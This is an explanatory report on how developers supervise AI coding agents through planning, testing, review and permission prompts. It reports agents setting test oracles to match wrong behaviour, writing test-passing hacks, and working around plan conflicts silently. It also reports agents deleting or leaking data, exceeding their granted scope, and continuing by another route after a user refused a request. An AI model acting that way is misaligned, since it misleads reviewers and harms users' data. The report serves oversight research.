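# Supervising AI coding agents: the human work of checking code, maintaining tests and sorting feedback

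## Background: vibe coding, coding agents and software tests

A coding agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and tests, and continues until its output marks the task as finished. Coding agents went from research prototypes to everyday products during 2025, and many developers now type little of their own code. Their work has moved towards supervision, which covers everything a developer does to direct, watch, check and correct an agent, from the first plan to the last review.

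### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a software project it needs a harness, an ordinary program that passes text to the model and carries out the requests in its replies. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a four-step loop. First, the harness sends the model the task description. It then searches the reply for a sign that the task is complete and for tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format to take actions such as opening a file or running a command. Before a sensitive tool call, it can ask the developer for permission. Finally, it runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop continues until a reply indicates that the task is complete.

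Those appended results distinguish an agent from a chatbot that writes code. If an edit breaks the program, the error message goes into the next query, so the model can use it in its next attempt. With a chatbot, a person has to run the code and paste the error message back into the chat.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a software project is usually far larger. The agent therefore searches the project for files relevant to the task. Developers often add guidance files, plain-text notes stored with the code that list information such as test commands and conventions to follow. The harness adds these files to each conversation.

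The settings determine how much of this a developer sees. Some developers approve every edit and every command. Others let the harness accept all tool calls and come back to a finished change. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about both habits. They call the decision to let an agent run a command, read a file or use a service "action approval", and they distinguish it from reading the code afterwards. The distinction matters because a command can delete data, and a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished code.

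### From request to merged change

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but charges a customer who spends exactly 50. A developer types a request: orders of exactly 50 euros should ship free, so fix this and add a test. The agent searches the project for the word "shipping", opens the file that turns up and changes one line. The outcome is a diff, the set of lines that a change adds, alters or removes:

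```diff
 def shipping_cost(order_total):
-    if order_total > 50:
+    if order_total >= 50:
         return 0
     return 5
```

A minus sign marks the old line and a plus sign marks the new one. The change replaces "greater than 50" with "greater than or equal to 50", so the condition now includes 50 itself.

The agent saves the change as a commit, a labelled snapshot in the project's history, and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the team's shared code. This triggers continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds the program with the change and runs the test suite, the project's collection of automated tests. If a test fails, the agent or the developer revises the change. Meanwhile, a colleague and often an automated reviewer read the diff and leave comments. Once the tests pass and a reviewer approves, someone merges the change into the shared code.

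A colleague can read a one-line fix in seconds, but an agent can just as easily open a pull request of several thousand lines, which goes to the same colleague for review.

### What a test can and cannot tell

Reading code at that scale is slow, so developers rely on faster ways to check it. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, asked about trust in AI output in its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Of the 14,304 people who answered, 48% said they trust it when they can easily verify it, the most common answer.

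A unit test is about the cheapest form of verification there is. It runs one small piece of the program and compares the result with an expected value. For the shop, the agent might write this one:

```python
def test_order_of_exactly_fifty_ships_free():
    cost = shipping_cost(50)
    assert cost == 0
```

The first line names the test, the second runs the function on an order of 50 euros, and the third checks that delivery is free. The test fails with the old code, because the function returns 5, and passes with the new code.

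The third line contains the test oracle, which determines whether an output is right or wrong. An oracle can be wrong if its writer misunderstands the requirement. If the developer had left the rule vague and the model had interpreted it as "more than 50 euros", the agent could have kept the old code and written a test that expects a charge of 5. The test and CI would both pass, but the customer would still be charged for delivery.

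Teams also look at coverage, the share of the code that a test suite executes. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the usual approximation of how adequate a suite is, but it is a rough one. Together, a test with an order of 80 euros and a test with an order of 20 execute every line of the shipping function, so coverage is 100%. Both tests also pass on the faulty code, because neither uses an order value near the boundary.

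Mutation testing exposes that kind of gap. A tool plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests to see whether any fail. If the tool turns `>=` back into `>`, the test with 50 euros fails, as it should, but the tests with 80 and 20 still pass. This shows the developer that those two tests don't check the boundary. Mutation testing takes extra computing time because each planted fault needs another run of the tests.

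Tests can also become outdated when the software changes. If the shop raises its threshold to 60 euros, the test above fails even though the new code is right. This is a false alarm, a signal that doesn't point to a real fault. Another test might expect a charge on an order of 49 euros, to check the case just below the old threshold. It becomes a stale test, because it still passes but no longer checks anything close to the threshold, and no failure alerts developers to the problem. Milanese and colleagues point out that adding a test is largely self-contained work, whereas changing or deleting one requires knowing what it checks and why that should change. Developers use the medical word triage for deciding which failing tests, review comments and bug reports to act on, postpone or dismiss.

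### From vibe coding to agentic vibe coding

In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted on X about a habit he called vibe coding, now the best-known name for programming by request. *Vibe Coding*, an entry on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, quotes the post at length. Karpathy dictated his requests by voice and accepted every change the tool proposed. "I don't read the diffs anymore," he wrote. He pasted error messages back in without comment, which usually fixed the errors. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. The term now means building software by describing what one wants and accepting the generated code largely unread. *Vibe Coding* recommends the method only for disposable software with a small audience, because the results often have problems with correctness, security and maintainability.

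Karpathy took a similar view a year later. In a post of 4 February 2026, which gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reproduces, he recalled that models had been weak enough in early 2025 that people mostly used vibe coding for throwaway projects and demos. He proposed the name "agentic engineering" for the professional practice that had developed since.

*The role of developer skills in agentic coding*, a memo from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, described close supervision of coding agents on 25 March 2025, about seven weeks after Karpathy's first post on vibe coding. Its author, a programmer with more than 20 years' experience, had spent several months using agents on existing code. The author had "intervened, corrected and steered all the time" and often decided not to keep the changes. In one case, a build ran out of memory, and the agent raised the memory limit without checking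 why the build needed so much.

Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Coding with AI*, analysed 57 YouTube videos in which experienced practitioners talked about coding with AI, and ranked the styles by how much human engineering each involves. Vibe coding involves the least and agentic coding the most, with AI-assisted coding, where people still write and design with a tool's help, in between. Agents write more of the code than assistants do, but the ranking makes sense if engineering means dividing up the task, testing what comes back and fitting the pieces together.

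Agentic vibe coding means directing one or more coding agents in plain language and using plans, tests and review instead of writing the code oneself.

### The SkyWalking rewrite

*Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project*, published in March 2026 by a maintainer of Apache SkyWalking, describes in detail how he used the method under difficult conditions. SkyWalking is a nine-year-old open-source program for monitoring other software, with hundreds of installations in live use. Its users write processing rules in small special-purpose languages, and the maintainer wanted to replace the engine that runs those rules. Users' dashboards, alerts and scripts depended on the old engine's behaviour, so he could change any of the engine's internals but had to keep its external behaviour the same. In about five weeks he changed roughly 77,000 lines across 10 major pull requests.

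The maintainer delegated nearly all of the coding. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote most of the code, in a mode that sets out a plan for approval before editing. Google's Gemini reviewed every major pull request, and OpenAI's Codex took on small, well-defined jobs and audited the tests. The maintainer made the design decisions himself, including which parts could change and which had to stay byte-for-byte identical, such as the rule syntax, the configuration keys and the names of the measurements. When Claude Code ran into something that conflicted with the plan, it tended to write code around it without flagging the conflict. He would then press escape to cancel the task, correct the plan and start again, which he describes as a regular part of the work.

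He relied on tests to catch the agent's mistakes, and he designed the most important ones before the agent wrote the code they would check. More than 1,290 rule expressions ran through both the old engine and the new one, and the results had to match. This solved the oracle problem because the old engine supplied the right answers, but a team building a new feature has no such reference. Every pull request also had to pass the project's existing end-to-end tests, which start the entire server with real storage attached.

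Even so, passing tests misled the maintainer at times. Claude Code sometimes wrote a hack that passed one test but didn't fit the rest of the codebase. It also sometimes set a test's expected value to match the wrong behaviour, like the shop test that expects a charge of 5. Codex found cases of this when it audited the tests. The maintainer concluded that he had to review both the results and how the code reached them.

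He says the job would have taken 5 to 8 months of senior engineering "by conventional estimates", which would make the agents' version about four to seven times faster. That figure is uncertain because nobody did the rewrite by hand for comparison, and he does not report the hours he worked in those five weeks or the faults that users found later. He also knew the system deeply and started with a strong test suite, so the account is better evidence that the method can work on a mature project than of how much time it saves on an ordinary one.

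### How common coding agents are

Agents leave traces in public code, such as guidance files and lines that credit an agent as co-author of a commit. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 active GitHub projects and estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% of them showed agent use on 21 February 2026. In a follow-up paper, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found traces in 72% to 76% of 12,794 projects created since the end of August 2025. The share among the older projects, measured in the same round in early April, was 26% to 33%.

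Developers can switch most of these traces off, so the counts are probably too low. The figure for new projects may be too high, because many of those projects are themselves tools for AI agents. Each project also had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code within months to enter the sample, which is easier with an agent. *Agent Trends*, a running index from the small research firm Amplifying, is rougher but more recent. In its sample of public pull requests up to 27 September 2026, 32.5% carried an agent's mark.

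Surveys of developers give higher numbers. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that use of agents at work rose from 31% in the company's 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller follow-up of 1,100 people in late April 2026, while daily use rose from 14% to 37%. In the next full survey, of more than 30,000 people, 66% of those who already used AI tools used coding agents, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 31% and 59% because it excludes developers who don't use AI tools. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports the highest figures. Of more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July 2026, 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily.

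Part of the gap comes from who answered. Stack Overflow's follow-up included students, researchers and executives, while JetBrains counted only people who program as part of their job. JetBrains also sells coding tools, though it reweights the answers so that its own customers do not dominate. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample either, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. The direction is the same in all the surveys, although the exact level varies with the respondents.

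In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which draws on the same survey, developers estimated that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's work code in full. In March 2025, *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* had dismissed the idea that AI would write 90% of its author's code autonomously within a year. The average developer is still far below that level, but about 22% estimate that agents write more than 80% of their code.

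## The stages of supervising a coding agent

Long before coding agents existed, people supervised machines that did the detailed work on their own, such as autopilots and industrial robots. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided this supervision into stages, and researchers have now adapted his model to coding agents.

### Sheridan's model of supervisory control

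Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, use "supervisory control" to mean a person starting, monitoring and adjusting a process that a computer otherwise controls. They compare it to managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff work out the details and report back with a summary. How involved the manager has to be depends on how capable the staff are.

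Supervision is a cycle of five steps: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. For example, a pilot chooses a route and an altitude (plan) and enters them into the autopilot (teach). During the flight, the pilot watches the instruments and makes small adjustments (monitor), and takes manual control if something goes wrong (intervene). Afterwards, the pilot uses the experience to plan the next flight better (learn).

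The steps also form loops of different lengths. Small adjustments happen within monitoring, with little or no delay. Interventions take longer to lead to new instructions, and lessons take longer still to reach the next plan. In *Automation*, a short undated statement, Sheridan adds diagnosing problems to the list as a sixth function and says that no single model covers all supervision of automation.

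### From five steps to seven stages

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) tested how well the model fits coding agents by watching 19 experienced developers. Each developer brought a task from a real project and worked on it with their usual agent for about 40 minutes, thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they had supervised the agent. The researchers drafted a set of stages from the first eight sessions and checked it against the other 11, which led them to drop one stage and add a loop. The final seven stages were plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets.

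To see how these fit together, suppose the online shop with free delivery from 50 euros starts to accept vouchers. If a customer uses a 10-euro voucher on a 55-euro order, the shop wants to charge for delivery because the price is now 45 euros. A developer asks an agent to make this change.

The developer starts with a plan. Under this plan, the threshold applies to the price after vouchers, the agent must leave the tax code alone, and the work is done when the customer is charged for delivery on the 55-euro order. The agent may suggest changes, and the two revise the plan until the developer is satisfied.

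In Sheridan's model, the next step would be to teach the machine by translating the plan into commands it can execute. A coding agent can work directly from a plan in ordinary language, so the plan also serves as its first instructions. One participant said "the planning itself was the teaching." Teaching remains a separate stage only for corrections.

While the agent works, the developer monitors it by reading its commands and file changes. If the agent opens the tax code, the developer can send a reminder without stopping it. If it starts rewriting the whole checkout, the developer stops the run and goes back to planning. When nothing looks wrong, the developer may leave the agent alone. Participants insisted that this waiting was different from monitoring. One participant used the time to plan and start another task, and another watched YouTube.

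Some developers watch their agents much more than others. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, rarely did so. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly.

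When the agent finishes, the developer reviews the result by running the tests, reading the diff and trying out the checkout. A 55-euro order with 10 euros paid by gift card now has a delivery charge. That is wrong, because a gift card is a way of paying and doesn't lower the price. The plan never mentioned gift cards, and the agent treated them as vouchers.

Gaps like this one help explain why review became a separate stage. A participant told Park and colleagues that a plan can't capture everything he intends, and that the agent's guesses only become visible in the finished work. Sheridan's five steps include this kind of check in monitoring, which makes sense when an operator can see on a dial whether the process is going well. But a coding agent can work unwatched for an hour and produce a diff that someone then has to judge as a whole. Sheridan came close to separating review from monitoring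 in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984), which lists discovering when the machine "fails or completes its task" between monitoring and intervening.

The developer can correct the mistake by teaching the agent or by fixing the code manually. To teach the agent, the developer explains that gift cards are a form of payment and lets it try again, which leads back to monitoring or waiting and then to another review. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers felt they had to review all the code again after each such round, because the agent might have changed other parts of it. If the checkout page also has a typo, fixing it by hand is faster than describing it to the agent, and the developer then checks the page again.

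Finally, the developer may update assets, the files and other resources that guide later work. Here, the developer could add a line to the project's guidance file saying that vouchers reduce the price but gift cards do not. This optional stage replaces Sheridan's "learning", but the lesson is now stored in a file that the agent will load next time as well as in the developer's memory.

The seven stages are a useful description, but the study may have exaggerated their resemblance to Sheridan's. Park and colleagues showed participants Sheridan's model before they drew their diagrams, although participants were told not to feel bound by it. Thinking aloud in front of a researcher may also have made participants watch their agents more closely than usual.

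### What developers write about supervision

Park and colleagues then used the seven stages to analyse discussions on Reddit. They collected 41,757 posts from three developer forums, dated between 17 May and 17 August 2026. A language model helped screen the posts and tagged passages about any of the stages. The researchers took the threads with the most tagged passages and removed one that promoted a product, which left 102 threads with 12,912 comments. They checked the tags by hand in an initial random sample of 30 threads and got 1,114 excerpts.

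| Stage | Excerpts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Review | 366 | 33% |
| Update assets | 230 | 21% |
| Plan | 204 | 18% |
| Teach | 127 | 11% |
| Wait | 74 | 7% |
| Monitor | 73 | 7% |
| Manual fix | 40 | 4% |

The counts show that developers who discuss supervision in detail say a lot about review. Dhanorkar and colleagues found the same in their interviews, where review was the most discussed form of oversight.

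The excerpt counts don't show how developers spend their time, partly because people have more to write about a new review routine than about correcting a typo by hand. The researchers' selection also favoured posts about such routines. On the Claude Code forum, which supplied 70 of the 102 threads, they kept posts labelled as tips or tutorials and left out rants and bug reports. The review category also includes checks that developers had handed to tests or to other agents, so not all of its 366 excerpts are about people reading code.

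### What developers do when someone watches

Observation gives a better idea of what people do. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience use agents on their own tasks, and surveyed another 99. They did this between August and October 2025, about a year before the Reddit study.

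Nine of the 13 were working in a field they knew well and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. When something needed revising, five of them asked the agent to do it and four edited the code themselves. Manual fixing therefore looks much more common than its 4% share of the Reddit excerpts suggests, although nine people are too few for a reliable rate. Survey respondents felt they had to modify the agent's code about half the time.

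Three other developers were working on unfamiliar tasks and did not always read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and the program's output instead, and two of them refused to let the agent install certain packages. Even these developers kept some control, which supports the claim in the paper's title that professionals don't vibe code.

The observed developers also gave their agents few steps at a time, a median of 1.8 per prompt. Two had plans of 70 steps or more but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. By contrast, one developer in the Reddit study reported that good plans let agents run "for days without interruption." Agents improved a great deal in that year, which may explain some of the difference. But Huang and colleagues watched people work for 45 minutes each, while the Reddit comment is one person's account of a success.

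The researchers sent their survey to people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% responded. The respondents are therefore probably keener on agents than the average developer, which makes their insistence on control more striking.

### Three demands that run through the stages

Park and colleagues found three demands on developers that came up at several stages. One is to keep the agent's work in line with the developer's intent. Agents changed the criteria in a plan or added work nobody had asked for, and developers had to notice this while monitoring or reviewing. Correcting it could make things worse, because over a long session an agent sometimes built on its own earlier assumptions. Eight of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed complained of similar problems, such as extra files and unnecessary packages.

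Developers also have to enforce code quality, because code can do what the plan requires and still be repetitive or hard to maintain. In the shop, the agent might copy the delivery calculation into the voucher code instead of reusing the existing function. The shop would correctly charge for delivery on the 55-euro order, but the next time the threshold changed, someone would have to update it in two places.

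The third demand is to keep understanding the software. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues spent quite a while working out the agent's code to make a very small change, something like a font size. Another read every line because colleagues made decisions in meetings that relied on him knowing exactly how the code worked. Some developers on Reddit still wrote the difficult parts themselves so that they would keep understanding the software.

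### Planning more to correct less

Many developers on Reddit responded to these demands by putting more work into the plan. They listed the files the agent could change, stated what it must not do, and defined what would count as finished. Some had the agent interview them until it had no more questions. Others had one model write the plan and another criticise it.

Stating the limits of a task in the prompt seems to help keep an agent within them. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a pilot experiment by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of harmless tasks. The agent never acted outside the request when the prompt ended with a list of what was authorised and what was out of scope, compared with 17.1% of runs without the list.

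The fullest version of this approach is spec-driven development, in which developers and agents write a detailed specification before any code. The specification outlasts the chat session, so colleagues can review it and later agents can read it. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub projects, nearly all added in 2025 or later.

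Planning a large change takes a lot of work. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) is a case study of one such change to a 717,000-line program. The agent checked the specification against the code in 14 sessions averaging 35 minutes, or about eight hours in total. These checks produced about 85 corrections and raised the count of affected files from 110 to 160. The change spanned 189 files, so the plan still seems to have missed some.

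It is unclear whether planning is worth the effort. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) finds code much easier to review when it follows his own specification. According to *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, practitioners say that specifications make agents more reliable but that both planning and review take more work, and most of the evidence comes from companies that sell the tools. Developers also disagree about how much planning an agent can do. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 13 respondents considered agents suitable for high-level planning and 23 did not.

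A good plan can also make people check less than they should. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and checked it instead of the code. In the shop example, a developer who did this would have missed the gift cards.

### Handing supervision to other agents

Developers also pass some of the checking to other agents. On Reddit, they described having models from different companies review each other's work, or running separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity. Some used hooks, small programs that run automatically at a set point, for example to start a test after every edit. A hook runs every time, even in a long session where an agent may ignore a written instruction.

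Reviewing agents take over routine checks from the developer, but someone still has to decide what they look for, what happens when they find a problem, and when the review loop should stop. One developer built a relay that passes messages between Claude and Codex, and set it to freeze and alert him whenever something unusual happened. Several people found that, for small edits, starting this process took longer than making the change.

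Reviewing agents can help check intent and quality, as Codex did when it found wrong expected values in the SkyWalking tests. They help less with the developer's understanding, since a developer who reads only the verdict learns little about the code. One interviewee trusted a result more when two agents gave similar answers to the same prompt, but both agents may misread an ambiguous prompt in the same way.

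### Writing guidance that lasts

The remaining strategy is to write down a correction once so that nobody has to repeat it. Developers on Reddit kept lists of the agent's past mistakes, and one who was tired of writing the same review comments built an automatic check for those problems. Guidance files are the most common form of this strategy, and researchers have tested whether they help.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents with and without such files. On 138 tasks from 12 projects, files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could be chance. Agents did slightly worse with files generated by a language model than with no file, which could also be chance. The agents followed the files' instructions, but this led them to explore and test more, and costs rose by over 20% on average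 with the generated files.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with two newer agents. Most of the near misses he examined came from weak implementation, which background facts about the project would not have fixed. But with at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A warning in a context file that the full test suite took over 20 minutes did seem useful. With it, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, although this result comes from only a few tasks.

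Both experiments judged the code by whether it passed hidden tests. Many developers write guidance for other reasons, such as keeping to a project's conventions or avoiding repeated review comments. A guidance file could help with either without changing the test results.

The instruction files that guide coding agents also need upkeep. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) found references that no longer matched the code in 23.0% of 356 projects. In tests reported in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents acted on outdated lines in two of three cases. In 133 runs that followed an outdated instruction, the agent cited the file beforehand only twice.

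A precise request reduced the problem in one of these cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 used an outdated folder in all 20 runs when the bug report was vague, but in only 4 when the report named the faulty function. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 19 runs to 12. Cleaning up the files is harder, because people often leave out why they added a line. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* also cites a count of popular GitHub projects in which 74% of the instructions for agents gave no reason. If the shop's developer writes only that gift cards do not reduce the price, a colleague who finds the line two years later can't tell whether it reflects a tax rule, a business decision or a bug that someone has since fixed.

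## Watching an agent and approving its actions

A developer can write in a guidance file that an agent must stay away from the customer database, but nothing forces the agent to comply. A permission request stops the agent until the developer responds, but these requests come while the work is under way, sometimes hundreds of times in a session.

### Harm that leaves no trace in the diff

Suppose the shop's agent tries out the voucher change by running a script that first empties the order table. If the script's settings point to the live database, it deletes real customers' orders. The diff still contains a few correct lines about delivery charges and the tests pass, so someone who read every line would have no reason to reject it.

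Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists similar cases from the company's incident log. Agents deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to run database migrations in production.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 207 of them, the agent had done harm or someone had demonstrated an attack. Agents overwrote files in 44% of these cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where version control doesn't record changes. Of the reports that made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% described a loss that was at least partly permanent. In 56 of the 290 reports, the agent had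 failed to follow an explicit user instruction. In half of those, the instruction had dropped out of the context window when the harness shortened a long conversation.

People rarely report uneventful sessions, so these cases don't show how often things go wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from the company's customers, about half of them for software engineering, Claude classed only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. If that rate holds for coding sessions, an agent that takes 300 actions would take two or three irreversible ones.

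### What a permission prompt shows

A permission prompt usually shows the command that the agent wants to run and lets the developer allow it once, allow it from now on, or refuse. Zhong and colleagues reproduce one from Codex. The user had asked the agent to replace the word "hello" in a single file. The prompt displayed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched for the result. The part that mattered was this:

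```
sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo
```

To understand what they are approving, a developer has to know that `sed -i` overwrites the file without keeping a copy and that the two dots lead out of the current folder. The prompt also had an option to stop asking about `sed -i`. Choosing it would also approve later edits to other files, which is a much bigger decision than changing one word.

A short command like `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains. If a package is compromised, an ordinary build command can run code that copies the developer's private login key. The developer has to predict effects that the command's text doesn't list, then decide whether they fit the task and whether they can be reversed.

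Clearer wording helps, but people still approve many actions that go beyond the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group of 34 had to allow or deny every action, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. They approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task, or 40%. Some of these were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. But 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

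### How developers decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests between June and August 2026, then used their answers to design a survey. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (respondents could choose several answers). Many described shortcuts, such as checking only which file the request named.

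About three quarters of them looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These preferences can conflict, because an agent with read-only access can still read a password, and the file that contains it may have an ordinary name such as `settings`.

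Developers also considered whether an action made sense for the task, and 67.3% were less willing to approve one that didn't. This judgment is hard to express in permission settings. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. Its permissions allowed this, but he hadn't asked for it.

Refusals can be just as ambiguous. Another interviewee turned down several of Codex's requests during a debugging session. Codex then stopped asking and continued by another route, and he couldn't tell whether that route respected the limits he had tried to set. Developers often want an agent to look for an alternative, but refusing one command doesn't make clear whether they object to that command or to the whole idea.

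Of the 115 volunteers in this study's full sample, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. But almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues asked the same people about code review and action approval to check whether a careful reviewer is also a careful approver. They recruited through LinkedIn posts, referrals and Prolific, a paid research panel, in August and September 2026. Respondents could earn six US dollars, and the open link drew many poor responses. Of 583 submissions, the researchers removed 122 for problems such as duplicates and failed attention checks, 251 for finishing too quickly, and seven more after manual checks, which left 203. The speed cutoff probably removed some honest respondents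 too. The main results pointed in the same direction among the 124 people from the open link and the 79 from Prolific.

Of those 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, and 67% among the rest. This gap could easily be due to chance, although the sample can't rule out a moderate difference.

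The 61% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes anyone who often skipped close review for even one type of action. A developer who approves web searches without close review but studies every deletion is counted. For individual types, the share of all respondents who often skipped close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and other outside services. Skipping close review can be sensible when the action is familiar and low-risk, but 21% is still high for access to secrets.

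Developers who inspected diffs, however, were less likely to approve without checking four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but people who read diffs may also be more cautious in general.

Respondents also rated how independently their agents worked in 11 activities, on a scale from one to five. More respondents gave a high rating to testing (53%) than to planning (34%), but differences between activities explained only 2.1% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. The developer therefore predicts an agent's independence much better than the activity does. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and each developer's own pattern, such as trusting an agent with tests but not with documentation. Developers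 may well treat some activities as riskier than others, but they agree little on which ones.

### Why knowing the risks doesn't seem to help

In this survey, developers who had heard of agents going wrong reported checking less carefully than those who had not. Of the 147 who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported looser approval than the others for six of the seven types of action.

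After Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and for how they had joined the survey, the odds of approving without close review were still 2.76 times as high among those who knew of incidents (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). This weakens the obvious explanation, that people who use agents more hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, but doesn't rule it out. The survey didn't count prompts, and two people who both use agents daily may see 10 or 300.

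The same gap could also come from relying on self-reports, because someone who has read about leaked passwords may be quicker to notice and admit careless clicking than someone who has never thought about it and sincerely believes they are careful. A habit of answering "often" to everything is a less likely cause, because the result held without the 12 people who gave the same answer for all seven types. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a developer who approves everything has more chances to witness an incident.

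If any of these explanations is right, awareness could have a real benefit that the finding doesn't reflect, so the finding doesn't show that warnings make people careless. But it gives teams no reason to expect that warning developers about the dangers will make them read prompts.

### Less typing, more concentration

Supervisors also have to divide their attention between approval requests and the rest of their work. In the same survey, 83% said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. The most demanding were understanding code they hadn't written (59%), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%) and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

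Some developers avoid the burden by not delegating. When asked why they sometimes worked without an agent, 59% said doing the task themselves was faster or easier, and 38% said guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task.

Respondents who found supervision more demanding also tended to report less satisfaction, more self-doubt and more worry about their jobs. About a quarter of respondents said agents both made coding more enjoyable and reduced their satisfaction with the work. Half admitted they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This was more common among people who found approval requests and other interruptions draining, but the correlation was weak (0.22), and it's impossible to tell from a one-off survey which came first.

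### Getting used to prompts

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps turning out to be harmless, which psychologists call habituation. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring".

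Usage data fit this account. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported earlier. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence, because most commands are safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do push back when asked about the direction of the work.

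The same article describes an experiment that tested attention directly. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

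The testers had no files of their own to lose, so developers guarding their own projects may do better. The company was also using the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The decline looks like habituation, but testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue is unlikely to be the whole problem. Prompts may also be easy to click away because they interrupt other work and look alike.

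Reviewers of finished changes may drift in a similar way. *Habituation at the Gate* tracked people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers' approval rate rose over time by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot's pull requests and by 3.8 points for those of Devin, another coding agent. Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, it rose for 65% and fell for 35%. The paper attributes the trend more to habituation than to well-founded trust, based on how much effort reviewers put into their comments. But a reviewer who had rightly learned to trust an agent would also have less to comment on.

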